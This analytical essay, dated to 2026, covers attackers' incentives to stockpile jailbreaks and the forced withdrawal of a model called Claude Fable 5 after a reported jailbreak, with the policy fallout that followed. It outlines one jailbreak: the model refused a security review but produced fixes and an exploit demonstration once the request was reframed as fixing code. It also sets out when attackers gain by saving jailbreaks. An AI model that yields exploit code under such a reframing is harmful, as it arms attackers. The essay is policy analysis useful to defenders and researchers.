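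Old jailbreaks can keep working for a long time if a developer does little to stop them. FAR.AI, for example, broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with mostly public techniques. But attackers don't need to save a jailbreak for Grok 4.5, because finding a new one costs about $58. Jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are scarce enough to be worth saving, but those companies also work hardest on their safeguards, so a saved jailbreak probably stops working sooner.

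Jailbreaks are also harder to save for later than software exploits. An attacker can privately test an exploit on their own copy of the software, but to check that a jailbreak still works on a hosted model, they have to send it to the developer's servers, where monitoring may catch it.

### Rival attackers

Rivals affect the decision to wait more than the essay suggests. It treats discovery by someone else as one more thing that shortens a jailbreak's half-life, but each rival also has to choose between using the jailbreak now and saving it. If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months when only one attacker has it, a second attacker who is equally likely to get it patched by using it cuts the half-life to 6 months and the best delay from 13 months to 4.4. With three such rivals, the half-life is 3 months and there is no point in waiting. Attackers who expect their rivals to use the jailbreak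 early also have reason to use it even earlier themselves.

Axelrod and Iliev reached a similar conclusion about the market for software exploits. When people put more effort into finding flaws, others rediscover any given flaw sooner, so whoever holds an exploit for it should use it sooner. Public red-teaming and bounties should therefore reduce hoarding even when they don't uncover the jailbreak an attacker is saving.

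An attacker who has several jailbreaks can avoid the dilemma by using the weakest one that works and saving the rest.

### Evidence of hoarding

There is no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. The essay calls it "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are, by analogy with software exploits, but cites no examples. Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal either.

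The attacks that developers have seen can't show whether attackers are saving better ones. Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts had not become more complex, but a jailbreak that nobody uses does not appear in a collection of chats. Attackers with better jailbreaks would also be likely to use simple ones when those were enough. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes this point about software. Secret exploits are rare in ordinary break-ins partly because stolen passwords and phishing are cheaper, so their rarity doesn't show that they lack value. The suspected Chinese state group that misused Claude Code in 2025 made considerable progress by posing as security testers, but its behaviour could not show whether it had a better method in reserve.

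Some attackers are more likely than others to save their best jailbreaks. Axelrod and Iliev argue that if the stakes stay the same over time, the best policy is to use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as it works. Their examples are criminals who live off stolen credit cards and terrorists who want to cause harm at any time. States have more reason to wait, because a few crises matter far more to them than ordinary years. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by the attacks they see when the stakes are low.

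Tests by hired experts avoid much of this problem, since AISI's staff have no reason to hold back what they find. Bounty hunters might have a reason to wait, because rewards can rise. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak between April and July 2026, so a tester who found one in April and kept it secret until July could have earned twice as much if it still worked.

Developers could look for signs of hoarding by running each newly discovered jailbreak on models from a year earlier. If sophisticated jailbreaks that appear just after a launch usually work on the old models too, attackers may have been saving them, or may have only just thought of them. The test would be most informative if the jailbreaks failed on every earlier model, because then attackers couldn't have been saving them for long.

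## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and other reactions to public jailbreaks

The reaction to a jailbreak can itself cause harm. The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5. Three days after its launch in June 2026, a report by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide for almost three weeks.

The withdrawal is an imperfect test of whether public attacks backfire, because the report that led to it was private. Amazon gave the report to Anthropic, and officials heard about it from Amazon's chief executive. Two public claims from the same week had no confirmed effect on the government.

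### From launch to withdrawal

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order asking developers to let the government test their most advanced models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
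| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models for all users |
| June 26 | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

One of the public claims came from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, who posted screenshots of answers about subjects such as cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The company also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

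Pliny may have made an honest mistake about which model wrote the answers. When a classifier blocked a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, so a user could easily think they had jailbroken Fable 5. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and outsiders can't check the usage logs it relied on.

The more worrying claim came from Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team. He posted on launch day that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Within hours the testers had a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked on tasks in which the model takes several steps with tools. Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it did not mention AISI's progress.

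Amazon's finding reached the government almost by accident. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Jassy then mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they urged him to tell Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all the leading models were a concern. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning, but does not name them or describe what they said.

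The export controls required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. They covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the controls the first that the US is known to have placed on a particular frontier model.

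### Three accounts of one jailbreak

Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the fixes.

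Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that such demonstrations were the main worry (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams use them to understand a flaw and confirm a fix, but attackers can also build on them.

The government published much less. Its letter gave no details of the threat, and Anthropic says officials described the jailbreak only verbally. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest account the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Sacks also said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw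 the model, and that Amodei had refused.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without being jailbroken. It said government recalls over findings like this would stop every developer from releasing new models.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on June 12 trying to get the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to do so, with no details of the threat. Neither account makes clear whether Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or argued that it didn't need fixing.

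The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic because it had widened access to Mythos, including to a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic was separately fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models without restrictions. If these disputes contributed to the order, something else might have triggered it even without the jailbreak report.

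### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic's best evidence is its comparison with other models, in which even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The output in Amazon's report therefore gave attackers little or nothing new.

This doesn't prove that the technique was harmless. Amazon had tested it on known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. It matters more whether the technique would also have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

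Most of the outside security experts who spoke up sided with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that defenders need a model that can fix bugs and test the fixes, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter against the controls. It had over 40 signatories by June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and later about 100, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

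The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Two of the letter's arguments are also in tension. The signatories complain that the government took the best models away from defenders, but according to CyberScoop they also say that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models are about as good, defenders lost little because they could switch to them, while a gap in Fable 5's safeguards matters more if Mythos is much better.

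The public case that the jailbreak was serious came mainly from officials. Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition, but he assumed that the jailbreak reached the abilities that make Mythos special. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by promoting its product as a weapon. Girnus stopped short of defending the order, and noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports had mostly failed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, is highly critical of the administration but accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

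A short pause was defensible, because the officials had an alarming report from a credible company and could not check it in a day. The pause became harder to defend as the evidence came in. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

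The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that a Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

### What the shutdown changed

The most direct gain was a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence. This was partly right, because Anthropic blocked the technique but the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,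 reports that within days of the model's return, users complained that coding was more restricted.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier stops variants. If, as Anthropic says, the technique "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work", then the new classifier mostly stops people from doing that work. It is a clear improvement only if someone could have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks.

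Other gains may last longer. Anthropic set up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and opened the reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks. It promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The crisis did more to bring about the shared work on grading jailbreaks. That work could help officials tell a minor finding from a serious one, which they had no agreed way to do in June.

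The greatest harm to defenders was probably the loss of Mythos 5. Anthropic had given the model only to trusted partners for defensive work, so switching it off deprived defenders of a tool that few attackers could get. Selected US organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and others waited longer. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in the UK had lost access overnight. No public estimate exists of how many software flaws went unfixed as a result.

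Attackers lost less, because Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight models all stayed available. The order also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. French politicians urged Europeans to back companies such as Mistral AI, whose models the US government can't switch off. If customers move to developers with weaker safeguards, the order could increase misuse in the long run, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

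Developers also have a new reason to fear jailbreak reports, since one could lead to a forced withdrawal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fixing a typical reported jailbreak benefits a developer by 1 unit and a forced withdrawal harms it by 200. Inviting reports stops being worthwhile once more than one in 200 leads to a withdrawal. People who find a jailbreak but value the model might also hesitate to report it. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic.

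So far the evidence does not support this fear. Anthropic responded by inviting more reports, on more open terms than before, and no other developer is known to have closed a reporting channel because of the case. But a company that quietly discouraged reports would leave little public evidence.

### The contrast with GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a much gentler process that same summer, although testers had found broader jailbreaks in it.

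| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | A narrow jailbreak, shown on known and planted flaws | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks |
| Found by | Amazon | AISI |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| What it did | Imposed export controls | Asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners |
| Effect on ordinary users | Lost access for almost three weeks | Waited about two weeks longer |

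OpenAI previewed the model on June 26, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

One explanation for the different treatment is that GPT-5.6 is less capable. An official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they had not passed the bar Mythos set. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. A universal jailbreak of a weaker model can be less dangerous than a narrow jailbreak of a stronger one. But the gap in capability justifies the different treatment only if Amazon's jailbreak unlocked something weaker models couldn't do, and Anthropic's tests suggest it didn't.

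Timing probably mattered too. AISI attacked GPT-5.6 before launch, so OpenAI could work on the problems without withdrawing a public model. Anthropic had also arranged testing before launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that it had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. The companies differed more in how they responded to officials' requests, with OpenAI agreeing to delay its launch and Anthropic arguing.

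OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls are an implicit threat to every developer. Anthropic's earlier quarrels with the administration may also have counted against it, although Sacks denied any connection. The government has published no criteria, so nobody outside it can tell how much each factor mattered.

### US policy from June to December 2026

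Government testing is formally voluntary. The June 2 order asks developers for access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and gives the head of the NSA the final say on which models are advanced enough. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order does not authorise a licensing requirement. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

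Critics with different politics therefore see a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that events have confirmed this view, which its writer had put forward when Trump signed the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing, because officials act arbitrarily and after the fact. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

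The testing rules are still secret. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration finished them by August 3 without disclosing the document or what it measures. Companies don't have to publish the results of a review or even say that they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two criticisms are not independent.

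In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on an accord that he called morally binding. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech news report, lists the accord's promises: internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the force told AI companies to report incidents of rogue behaviour.

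The threat of another Fable-style order remains. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official on the new task force, vowed to use export controls and other powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no threshold defines when a company has failed to meet its commitments.

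On December 3, officials and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, they will have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The controls described so far concern models that act in unexpected ways, such as getting into systems they shouldn't. They do not cover what should happen when a person jailbreaks a model, which was the problem in June.

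### Other harms blamed on visibility

Some researchers fear that alarming jailbreaks will lead to a crackdown on the people who find them. There is no evidence that the Fable 5 case led to charges against anyone for good-faith testing. The best precedent comes from software, where in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement between governments, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered reporting flaws. Moussouris was among the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

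A similar accident could happen with jailbreaks. In November 2026 the US Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving advanced AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force's stated targets are foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters. Whether good-faith testers risk prosecution will depend largely on how the guidance defines misuse.

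Secrecy is a problem, but visible jailbreaks don't seem to have caused most of it. The June 2 order called for classified benchmarks a week before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic became more open after the shutdown, publishing its test results and a draft severity scale. OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidentiality agreements for biology testers reflect older worries about dangerous information and control over publication.

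The evidence for restricted access is stronger, since the government limited both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within a few weeks, but jailbreaks are only part of the cause. Anthropic had already limited Mythos to selected partners in April because of what the model could do. Jailbreaks do explain a less visible restriction, Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. Anthropic admits that this policy has hurt it with customers.

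Tests can also create false assurance, as they did with Fable 5. In the spring, Anthropic said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. By June it was selling one to the public, relying on new safeguards that testers had attacked for thousands of hours. AISI's progress and Amazon's finding then showed that the safeguards had gaps. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident".

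Still, Anthropic had said before the order that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so it had not claimed that the tests proved the model secure. There is also no public evidence that anyone did serious damage with a jailbroken Fable 5. The secret government reviews may create more false assurance than published tests do. When Altman said in September that the review of OpenAI's Astra model had been "productive", outsiders could not know what the model had been tested for or how it had done.

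### Whether a hidden weakness would have been fixed

People who favour open testing reply that developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about. Amazon's jailbreak partly supports this argument. Anthropic knew about it before the government did, but considered it a borderline case that was unlikely to be dangerous. Without the order, Anthropic might well have left the behaviour alone, or fixed it later with fewer false positives.

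OpenAI worked on the jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6 before launching the model, which shows that a repair doesn't require public alarm. The case for finding weaknesses and reporting them to the developer is therefore stronger than the case for publicising them.

Private reports don't always work, however, as Barton-Cooper found with SpaceXAI. Amazon's report led to a new classifier in less than three weeks, although the jailbreak it described was apparently far less dangerous than Barton-Cooper's. The most obvious difference is that someone with power over the developer had heard about Amazon's.
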